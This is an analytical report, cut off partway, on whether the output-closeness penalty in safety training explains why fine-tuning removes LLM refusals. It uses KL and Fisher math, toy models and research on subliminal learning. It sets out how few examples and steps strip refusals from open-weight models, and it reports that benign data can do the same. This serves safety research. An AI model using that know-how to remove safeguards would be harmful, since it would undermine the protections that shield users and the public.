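# Does closeness in output distribution explain why fine-tuning so easily removes safety training?

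## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces the base model. A base model learns a great deal from those documents, including how to write instructions for crimes, and nothing in its training discourages it from writing them on request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version, which had gone through safety training, gave none.

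Safety training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a separate reward model or automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The aligned model is the model after both stages, before any further training.

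Fine-tuning is any additional training that starts from a model's existing weights. Businesses often use it to adapt a model to work such as legal drafting or medical notes, and a well-known side effect is the loss of refusals. One explanation is that safety training often includes a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the model it started from, so the aligned model remains close to the unaligned one and a little fine-tuning can return it to that state. The problem with this explanation is that it involves two kinds of distance, since the penalty applies to outputs while fine-tuning changes weights.

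### How little fine-tuning it takes

Deliberately removing safety training is fast and cheap. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Each gradient step made one small adjustment to the weights to fit a batch of examples. The model answered 1.5% of the test requests harmfully before training, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that used ten examples and cost less than $0.20, and a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that removal takes only minutes and a few dozen examples.

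More surprisingly, the data need not be harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that complied with between 0% and 7% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned all the models' weights on 100 everyday instructions with helpful answers, for 25 gradient steps (five passes through the data in batches of 20). Compliance rose to between 60% and 86%, depending on the model, its earlier safety training and the dataset. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, though a smaller loss than after training on harmful data. Researchers often use the term "harmful fine-tuning" only for training on harmful data and contrast it with benign fine-tuning, as *RefusalGuard* does. This report uses it for any further training that removes safety behaviour,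 whatever the data or the motive.

The size of the effect varies widely. When Guo and colleagues replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them, compliance with harmful requests stayed between 0.1% and 24.5% after 100 examples. With 5,000 examples it reached between 9% and 59%. Their full fine-tuning also lowered the standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by almost 14 points, which a careful developer would have noticed. The standard Qwen model lost fewer than five points but still complied with 63.6% of harmful requests.

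Results also depend on when and how harm is measured. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then rarer again, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended with about the same rate as before fine-tuning. Some of the apparent harm was an artefact, because models that had learnt to answer multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, which the automatic judge often marked unsafe. A little fine-tuning often removes refusals, but no single number describes how much it removes.

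The problem is most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can undo these models' safety training and that developers cannot recall the weights after release. Several groups are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) repeats the Report's judgment that this work is promising but hard to make robust. Never teaching the model the hazardous material does seem to help. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning than methods applied after pretraining did. This fits the general idea that ordinary safety training leaves something intact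 for fine-tuning to bring back, but it does not show whether the penalty on outputs is the reason.

### The penalty in the training objective

In its standard form, given for instance by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, the objective of the reinforcement learning stage is reward minus a multiple of the distance from a reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

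Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a reply, and $r$ is the reward. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives each reply the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the reference model, whose weights stay fixed, gives it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

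$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling replies from the model in training, computing each reply's log-probability under both models, and averaging the difference. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural. Two identical models are 0 nats apart.

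The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at $\beta=0$ the objective does not depend on the reference model. For any positive $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one concentrates probability on the replies with the highest reward. Developers adopted the penalty for practical reasons. Shah and colleagues list the problems it is meant to prevent: drift away from coherent text, exploitation of errors in the reward model, and forgetting of general abilities. They do not list keeping the weights near their old values as a reason, and the formula does not include weight distance.

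Many recent recipes weaken the penalty or drop it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and the TMax recipe for terminal agents all omit it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for the safety training of reasoning models, keeps it with a coefficient of only 0.001 to 0.01. Other recipes, including the safety-training method in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), keep the penalty in its standard form.

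### The claim as a chain of five steps

Spelled out, the explanation needs all of the following.

1. The penalty keeps the aligned model's outputs close to the base model's.
2. Two models with close outputs have close weights.
3. Two models with close weights are only a few training steps apart.
4. Harmful fine-tuning heads towards the unaligned model that lies nearby.
5. If safety training had moved the outputs further, it would have been harder to remove.

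The fifth statement is the one a developer could act on, by lowering $\beta$ and letting the model move further. It is also a causal claim, so it could be false even if every fragile model were close to its base model, because something else could cause both the fragility and the closeness.

The penalty's role in output closeness is uncertain for three reasons. First, the reference model is often the model that has finished supervised fine-tuning rather than the base model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If that model already refuses harmful requests, the penalty keeps the aligned model close to one that is already partly safe. Second, the code may not match the formula. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, handles the penalty in a way that gives a biased gradient, so training does not optimise the stated objective. Third, closeness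 may not require the penalty. Lambert cites work on reinforcement learning without it, in which models that learn from their own samples still tend towards solutions near the starting model in KL divergence.

Safety training can also be easy to remove without the penalty. Guo and colleagues gave two versions of each model an extra round of supervised training on refusals, with no KL term in the loss. Afterwards, neither version complied with any of the test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, compliance rose to between 60% and 86% for both versions. The starting models had already been through earlier training, so this is not a clean test of a model trained entirely without a penalty. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims the penalty is the main cause.

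The argument moves from closeness in outputs to closeness in weights, and a reader can accept everything about the penalty and still doubt this step. Weight closeness means a small distance between two models' parameters, usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Small output differences would guarantee small weight differences only if every sizeable change in the weights showed up in the outputs. How strongly a change shows up depends on its direction, which the Fisher information matrix describes.

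Inferring training time from weight distance requires a further assumption about speed. Recovery time is the number of training steps that a stated fine-tuning procedure needs to bring back a suppressed behaviour, and fragility means a short recovery time. Both depend on the procedure as well as the model. The LoRA results show this. The same aligned models, trained on the same 100 harmless examples, lost most of their refusals under one method and few under the other, although their distance from the base model was the same in both cases.

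A fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests has not necessarily returned to the base model. *DataShield* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general without impairing its perception of harm. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring compliance back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that the model still represents what it needs for refusal but has stopped acting on it. If they are right, fine-tuning may produce a new unaligned model, different from the base model, and the distance back to the base model would be the wrong one to measure.

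### Closeness depends on the prompts

Output closeness means a small KL divergence between two models' distributions over replies to a stated set of prompts. The phrase has no definite meaning unless the set is stated.

Suppose that on some harmful prompt the base model refuses with probability 0.1192 and the aligned model with probability 0.8808, or roughly 12% and 88%. Treat the reply as a plain choice between refusing and complying. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then

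$$0.8808\,\ln\frac{0.8808}{0.1192}+0.1192\,\ln\frac{0.1192}{0.8808}\approx 1.52\ \text{nats}.$$

This figure is a minimum, because any change in the wording of the refusals or answers would add to it. Suppose that 1% of all prompts are harmful in this way and that the two models behave identically on the other 99%. The average divergence is then 0.01 × 1.52, or about 0.015 nats. On a set where half the prompts are harmful, it is 0.76 nats. A developer could therefore describe the same two models as far apart or nearly indistinguishable by choosing which prompts to average over.

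Complete refusal moves the model only a little further. A model that always refused this prompt would be $-\ln 0.1192$, or about 2.13 nats, from the base model, and 0.021 nats from it on average over all prompts. At ordinary settings, the penalty does little to prevent a model from changing its behaviour on harmful prompts almost completely. If a refusal earns one unit more reward than compliance, the best policy multiplies the odds of refusing by $\exp(1/\beta)$. Raising the refusal rate from 12% to 88% takes a factor of about 55, which corresponds to $\beta=0.25$. At $\beta=0.05$, the fixed value that Lambert gives for the open-instruct training code, the factor is nearly 500 million.

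Measurements on real models show the same split. Sun and colleagues computed the token-by-token divergence between their reasoning models before and after safety training. It was high throughout the reply on safety prompts and very low on general prompts. Their method includes a step designed to protect general reasoning, so the contrast may be sharper than usual. In the older chat models that Qi and colleagues examined, the divergence on harmful prompts was concentrated in the first few tokens.

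The divergence also depends on its direction, meaning which model's replies it averages over. The penalty averages over replies from the model in training, which is why it is at most 2.13 nats for complete refusal in the example. If the aligned model refuses 99.99% of the time, averaging over the base model's replies gives about 7.75 nats, because the base model often gives answers that the aligned model almost never gives. An attacker who trains on harmful answers raises the probability of these rare answers.

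Whether fine-tuning removes safety training depends on how close the aligned and fine-tuned models' outputs are on harmful prompts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, under the idealised assumption that the aligned model already gives exactly the replies its developers want. The loss of a safety skill after fine-tuning then equals the KL divergence of the aligned model from the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts that belong to that skill, with replies drawn from the aligned model. Those prompts may look nothing like the fine-tuning data. A developer who fine-tunes on mathematics and measures the divergence only on mathematics problems could therefore find it near zero even as the model stops refusing harmful requests.

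## When close outputs imply close weights in theory

We can infer almost nothing about the distance between two arbitrary models' weights from a small KL divergence between their outputs. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same text can make similar predictions with very different weights. Some changes to a single network's weights cancel out exactly, leaving every output unchanged. Inferring close weights from close outputs is more plausible when the two models are already near each other, because a simple formula then relates KL divergence to the distance between their weights. Safety training starts from the base model's weights, so the aligned and base models may well be close enough for this to apply.

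### The local formula

Change a model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a short vector with one entry per weight. For a single prompt $x$, the divergence of the old model from the new one is the average of $\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(y\mid x)$ over the old model's replies $y$. Write $g$ for the gradient of $\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with respect to the weights and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives. A Taylor expansion gives

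$$\ln\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(y\mid x)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\Delta^{\top}g+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta+O(\|\Delta\|^3).$$

The first-order term disappears on averaging. The probabilities of all possible replies sum to one at any setting of the weights, so their gradients sum to zero, and that sum is the average of $g$ over the model's own replies. Differentiating once more shows that the average of $-H$ equals the average of $gg^{\top}$. Averaging over prompts as well leaves

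$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F(\theta)\,\Delta,\qquad F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big].$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column per weight. For a direction $v$ of length one, the number $v^{\top}Fv$ is the curvature in that direction, which is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the model's replies change as the weights move along $v$. It is close to zero in a flat direction. The formula holds for either order of the two models in the divergence, because swapping them changes only the third-order error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, prove it for the order that the penalty uses, and Springer and colleagues use it for the opposite order.

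In a toy model, the formula is accurate for small weight changes but not for large ones. Suppose a single weight $w$ controls refusal, and the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w=-2$ it refuses 12% of the time, like the base model in the earlier example, and at $w=2$ it refuses 88% of the time, like the aligned model. The curvature at $w=-2$ is 0.105. For a step from −2 to −1.9, the formula is only about 5% too low. For the whole step from −2 to 2, it gives 0.84 nats instead of the true 1.52, because the curvature rises to 0.25 halfway. The formula can therefore underestimate the divergence on harmful prompts by almost half, even when these are only 1% of all prompts and the average divergence is 0.015 nats.

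The Fisher matrix also depends on the prompts. Springer and colleagues average it only over the prompts that belong to a given safety skill. In the toy model, the direction that controls refusal matters most for safety. Its curvature is 0.105 on harmful prompts but about 0.001 on the full mixture, so it looks nearly flat when measured on ordinary traffic.

### From small divergence to small distance

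If the largest curvature is $\lambda_{\max}$, a weight change of length $\|\Delta\|$ produces a divergence of at most about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$. Close weights therefore give close outputs. The explanation of fragility needs the reverse, and the reverse needs a lower limit on the curvature. If the curvature is at least $\lambda$ throughout the set of directions in which the weights moved, then

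$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ge\tfrac12\,\lambda\,\|\Delta\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda}}.$$

For the average divergence of 0.015 nats, the weights moved by at most 0.17 if $\lambda$ is 1, and by at most 17 if $\lambda$ is 0.0001. If $\lambda$ is zero, there is no limit. Springer and colleagues note that neural networks typically have high curvature in a few directions and almost none in most others. A useful $\lambda$ is therefore unlikely to hold across a whole language model, so the argument requires that training moved the weights only in the directions of higher curvature.

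The curvature also must not fall too far between the starting and final weights. Suppose safety training pushes the toy model from $w=-2$ to $w=20$, where it complies about twice in a billion attempts. The weight has moved by 22, but the divergence from the base model has leveled off at about 2.13 nats, its value for a model that always refuses. For that divergence, the bound calculated from the curvature at the starting point is only 6.4. Once a model nearly always refuses, further changes to the weight barely change its outputs, and safety training is designed to move models into this region.

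The same difficulty arises in research on internal representations, the vectors that a network computes between its input and its output. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) traces the failure to replies with almost no probability, where a large internal change adds almost nothing to the divergence. With an extra boundedness assumption, KL divergence does limit how different the representations can be. Neither result concerns weights, but the failure matters for safety because harmful answers are among the replies to which an aligned model gives almost no probability.

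### A bound for reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Suppose one update changes the weights by $\Delta$, and the new model's divergence from the model just before the update is at most $K$. Then

$$\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}\,\big(1+o(1)\big),$$

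where the last factor approaches one as $K$ shrinks. The theorem assumes that the log-probabilities are three times continuously differentiable, that $K$ is small enough for the third-order error to be negligible, and that the curvature is at least $\mu>0$ throughout the subspace in which the update lies. The proof is the calculation above with a careful treatment of the error, and it is sound.

The most important restriction is that the bound covers only one update. $K$ measures the divergence from the model just before that update, while the explanation of fragility concerns the divergence from the base model after all of training. Over $T$ updates, the weights can move by at most $T\sqrt{2K/\mu}$, a limit that grows with the length of training. A thousand updates of a millionth of a nat each could move the weights by up to 1.4 if $\mu$ is 1, and by up to 141 if $\mu$ is 0.0001. Applying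 the bound once to the whole of safety training would treat that training as one small change, and the toy model shows why a small average divergence does not justify this.

Zhu and colleagues do not measure $\mu$, because they consider direct measurements of curvature too computationally demanding for large reasoning models. As a proxy, they use the weights that are largest in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, while earlier work had found that supervised fine-tuning tends to change them. They conclude that reinforcement learning moves weights mainly in directions of low curvature. If so, most of the movement happens where $\mu$ is smallest and the bound is loosest.

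### What a shared starting point adds

The case for close weights is stronger when we consider the training process. Let $v$ be an exactly flat direction on the training prompts. Moving along $v$ does not change the log-probability of any reply the model could give, so every $g$ has a zero component along $v$. The gradients of the reward and of the KL penalty are both weighted averages of these vectors $g$, so they have no component along $v$ either. A plain gradient step from the base model's weights therefore does not move along $v$. Two models with separate origins can differ greatly along $v$ without any effect on their outputs, but there is no reason to expect such a difference between a model and its direct descendant.

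This is probably the best theoretical argument that a penalty on outputs also keeps weights close. It holds exactly only for a single step and for perfectly flat directions, and the flat directions shift as the weights change. Adam, the usual optimizer, also rescales the update to each weight, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) contains a related theorem. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on the numbers alone develops a preference for owls. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, if the teacher and student began from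 the same weights, then under suitable conditions gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the algebra behind it. Let both models start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher move to $\theta_0+\Delta_T$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs have changed by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that takes one gradient step to match them moves by

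$$\Delta_S\propto J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S\propto\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever the teacher's weight change has a first-order effect on the outputs. If the student minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, $F$ replaces $J^{\top}J$, and the last quantity becomes roughly twice the divergence between the two models. So imitating the teacher's outputs pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, at least at first.

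How much of the teacher's weight change the student can recover depends on which outputs it is trained to match. Different weight changes can have the same first-order effect on a given set of outputs, so matching those outputs cannot distinguish between them. Zhang and Chen calculated how much of the teacher's weight change the matched outputs determine in small image classifiers. When the student matched auxiliary outputs on 102,400 images of random noise, the recoverable part was about 97% as long as the full change. When a smaller network matched only its outputs for handwritten digits, while the teacher's change concerned pictures of clothing, the figure was about 56%. Safety training resembles the second case if its KL penalty mostly covers prompts that have little to do with harm.

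Experiments with different starting weights mostly support the theorem. Tang and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student only to copy some of the teacher's extra outputs, unrelated to digits, on random noise. The student then recognised 75.2% of digits if it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% if it did not, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers to everyday instructions scored 9.5% on a letter-counting test, against 9.3% for a control. Qwen students trained on such answers gained 16.8 and 32.5 percentage points in two versions of the experiment. The Nemotron model could learn the task, since direct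 training raised its score to 80.9%.

However, a shared start is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on number sequences, using small Pythia language models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. They compared each student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
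|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The shared start made a large difference here, but in a second family of models, OLMo, sharing only the initial weights helped no more than sharing only the pretraining text. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of numbers, pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason may be that simple statistics can transmit a preference. In Pythia, sequences that reproduced only how often the teacher used each number produced 40% to 92% of the effect. The transfer of a trait is therefore imperfect evidence that the student's weights moved towards the teacher's.

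Even when student and teacher start from the same base model, a student with billions of trainable weights can evidently fit the teacher's outputs without acquiring what else the teacher learned. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher with the same base model. A student that trained only a very small LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. Full fine-tuning can still transfer such traits, though Feng and colleagues find that it needs far more data. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer this way in a small Pythia model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore went too far in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* when they concluded from a similar contrast that the whole effect depends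 on LoRA.

The theorem supports the prediction that training an aligned model to imitate its base model's outputs will begin by moving it back towards the base model's weights, if the two are close enough. Here the aligned model is the student and the base model is the teacher, and the theorem applies because its algebra uses only the displacement between them. It does not cover most harmful fine-tuning, which uses answers that the base model did not generate.

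### Shared ancestry as a common cause

The local formula holds regardless of whether closeness in outputs causes closeness in weights or the reverse. Developers make the aligned model by training the base model for a limited time, usually at a low learning rate. That alone could keep both its outputs and its weights close to the base model's. The two kinds of closeness would then occur together because the aligned model started as the base model, and neither would explain the other.

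In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 320 steps of four updates each, at a learning rate of one millionth. Their optimizer, a variant of Adam, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update, so few weights could have moved by much more than 0.0013 over the 1,280 updates. This limit doesn't depend on the penalty coefficient $\beta$. If all 1.5 billion weights moved by 0.0013, the Euclidean distance would be about 50, so such a distance means little without knowing the number of weights.

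Zhu and colleagues deliberately left an explicit KL penalty out of these runs because it might have obscured how the weights move on their own. In a run of this kind, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily but stayed limited. Another run without the penalty, on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, left 79.7% of the stored weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model by other developers, on different data, left only 0.6% unchanged. These percentages don't measure how far the weights moved, and much of the 79.7% reflects rounding, since the unchanged share falls sharply at a higher learning rate. The algorithm also clips each update to limit how much the probability of any token can change, which itself restrains the outputs. Still, a model can evidently stay close to its starting point without the KL penalty meant to keep it there.

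The two readings predict different results if a developer varies only $\beta$ and fixes the base model, the data, the learning rate and the number of updates. If the penalty keeps the weights close, the distance between them should grow as $\beta$ falls. If shared ancestry is responsible, the distance should depend mainly on the learning rate and the number of updates, and lowering $\beta$ would do little to make safety training more durable. A developer could test the causal claim more directly by training two models to give matching outputs and comparing how quickly each reverts.

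### Reaching a nearby point

Even if an unaligned model lies close by in weight space, gradient descent may take a long time to reach it. Where the local formula holds, each training step towards a target model's outputs multiplies the remaining distance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=1$, gradient descent reaches a target 0.17 away in one step if the curvature in that direction is 1, but takes about 6,900 steps to cover half that distance if the curvature is 0.0001. A much larger learning rate would speed this up but would make training unstable in directions of higher curvature.

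However, fine-tuning can bring back a behaviour without covering the flat part of the distance between the two models, because that part hardly affects what the model does. Recovery time should therefore depend on how strongly the fine-tuning data push the weights in the few directions that control the behaviour, and the total distance may predict it poorly.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) shows that a small part of each training step can determine whether a student picks up its teacher's ability. In the digit-recognition version of subliminal learning, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. The student's updates were almost perpendicular to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity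 of 0.0075, yet it reached 55.3% accuracy. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight overlap wherever it was positive, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing. The intervention is artificial because it requires the correct digit labels, but it shows that two students with the same starting weights and the same fit to the teacher on the training inputs can differ in whether they learn to recognize digits.

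## Identical outputs, different fine-tuning speeds

Two models with exactly the same outputs can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show this. Suppose that it refuses a certain harmful prompt with probability

$$p=\sigma(ab)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-ab}}.$$

The balanced weights (1.414, 1.414) and the lopsided weights (20, 0.1) both have a product of 2, so both models refuse 88% of the time and the KL divergence between them is zero. After one step of gradient descent training each model to comply, at a learning rate of 0.01, the balanced model still refuses about 88% of the time, while the lopsided model refuses about 18%.

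The difference lies in how fast the product $z=ab$, known as the logit, responds to training. Training towards compliance reduces the loss $-\ln(1-p)$, whose derivative with respect to $z$ is $p$. The gradient is therefore $pb$ for the weight $a$ and $pa$ for the weight $b$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $a-\eta pb$ and $b-\eta pa$, and multiplying these gives the new logit:

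$$z'=z-\eta p\,(a^2+b^2)+\eta^2p^2\,ab.$$

The last term is tiny here, so the logit falls at a speed proportional to $a^2+b^2$. That sum is 4 for the balanced weights and 400.01 for the lopsided ones. The balanced model's logit drops from 2 to 1.96, for a refusal rate of 87.7%. The lopsided model's logit drops from 2 to −1.52, for a refusal rate of 17.9%.

The size of the gap depends on the training procedure. At a learning rate of 1, the balanced model's refusal rate falls to about 51% in one step. It can't fall below 50%, because equal weights receive equal updates and the product of two equal numbers is never negative, but a slight difference between the weights would remove this limit. The Adam optimizer also narrows the gap. Its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, so the logit's speed is proportional to $|a|+|b|$, which is seven times as large for the lopsided model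 as for the balanced one, rather than a hundred times. After one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.01, the balanced model refuses 87.8% of the time and the lopsided model 85.8%.

### What rescaling does to weight distance

A function-preserving reparameterization changes a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. In the simplest case, we multiply $a$ by some number and divide $b$ by it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) studies the same operation in networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ changes no output, but it divides the first layer's gradient by $\alpha$ and multiplies the next layer's by $\alpha$. At any minimum where the loss has some curvature,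 a suitable $\alpha$ can make the largest curvature arbitrarily high.

Dinh and colleagues were arguing about a different question, whether networks generalise well because training finds flat regions of the loss. They objected that flatness, unlike KL divergence, depends on how one writes down the weights. The same objection applies to explaining fragility by closeness in output distribution. Rescaling the balanced weights into the lopsided ones makes the Fisher matrix's largest curvature a hundred times as high but leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

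Rescaling also changes the raw distance between two models' weights. Suppose the base model has weights (1.414, −1.414), so it refuses 12% of the time, and the aligned model has the balanced weights. The two are 2.83 apart. Rescaling both models in the same way to (20, −0.1) and (20, 0.1) puts them 0.2 apart, while rescaling them in the opposite direction to (0.1, −20) and (0.1, 20) puts them 40 apart. All three pairs have the same outputs and the same divergence of 1.52 nats on this prompt. The Euclidean distance between two models therefore means little without knowing how their weights are scaled.

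The pair that is 40 apart also shows why the distance to the base model can be misleading. Its aligned model, (0.1, 20), is as lopsided as (20, 0.1) and falls to 18% refusal in one step. That step moves it less than 0.2, to about (−0.08, 20), which is an unaligned model different from its base model.

### Close outputs and dissimilar representations

The last stage of a language model also depends on a product. The network turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $f(x)$, stores a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$, and gives each token a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))$. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen and colleagues ask how much we can infer about these vectors from the probabilities.

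If two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every text, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's $f$ is an invertible matrix $A$ times the other's, and the differences between its token vectors are the other's multiplied by the inverse transpose of $A$. The choice of $A$ is the many-dimensional version of multiplying $a$ and dividing $b$ by the same number. So one model can be balanced and the other lopsided, with different fine-tuning speeds, even though their probabilities agree exactly.

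Near agreement guarantees much less. The paper's Theorem 3.1 states that for any positive $\epsilon$, however small, there are two models whose KL divergence is at most $\epsilon$ but whose $f$ vectors are far from being linear transformations of each other. The proof builds such a pair:

1. Give every token vector in the original model the same length $\rho$, and point each text's vector most nearly towards the vector of one favoured token.
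2. Make a copy in which the token vectors are shuffled among the tokens.
3. Move the copy's text vectors so that each text has the same favoured token as before, at the same angle.

The two models now always have the same most likely token but give the other tokens different probabilities. As $\rho$ grows, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability, so these differences add very little to the KL divergence. In a numerical example, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two sets of text vectors, which is 1 when they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

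Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance that, when small, guarantees similar representations. It compares how the log-probability of each token varies across texts and across tokens, so improbable tokens count too. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 0 means equivalent, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. In the numerical example, the stricter distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished. But the guarantee is weak for large models. With 4,096 dimensions, it is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00012, and even the small image classifiers in the paper were too far apart for it to apply.

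*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* shows that KL divergence bounds the distance between two models' logits too loosely to be useful when every token's probability is at least some floor $\tau$. The squared distance is then at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.00001, so the multiplier is at least 53 million.

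That paper also gives evidence that ordinary training can produce the mismatch. On a synthetic task, student networks trained to minimise their KL divergence from a teacher matched the teacher's 99.9% accuracy, but the average correlation between their representations and the teacher's was only 0.58. Students trained to match the teacher's logits reached a correlation of 0.999. Independently trained classifiers provide less direct evidence. Nielsen and colleagues found two with nearly equal test losses and differently arranged representations, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.13, so their outputs were not close.

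Many different sets of weights can produce the same representation, and neither paper measures how quickly its models can be fine-tuned. Theorem 3.1 also covers pairs of models that were not trained from a shared starting model, whereas an aligned model is trained from its base model.

### Rescaling before fine-tuning

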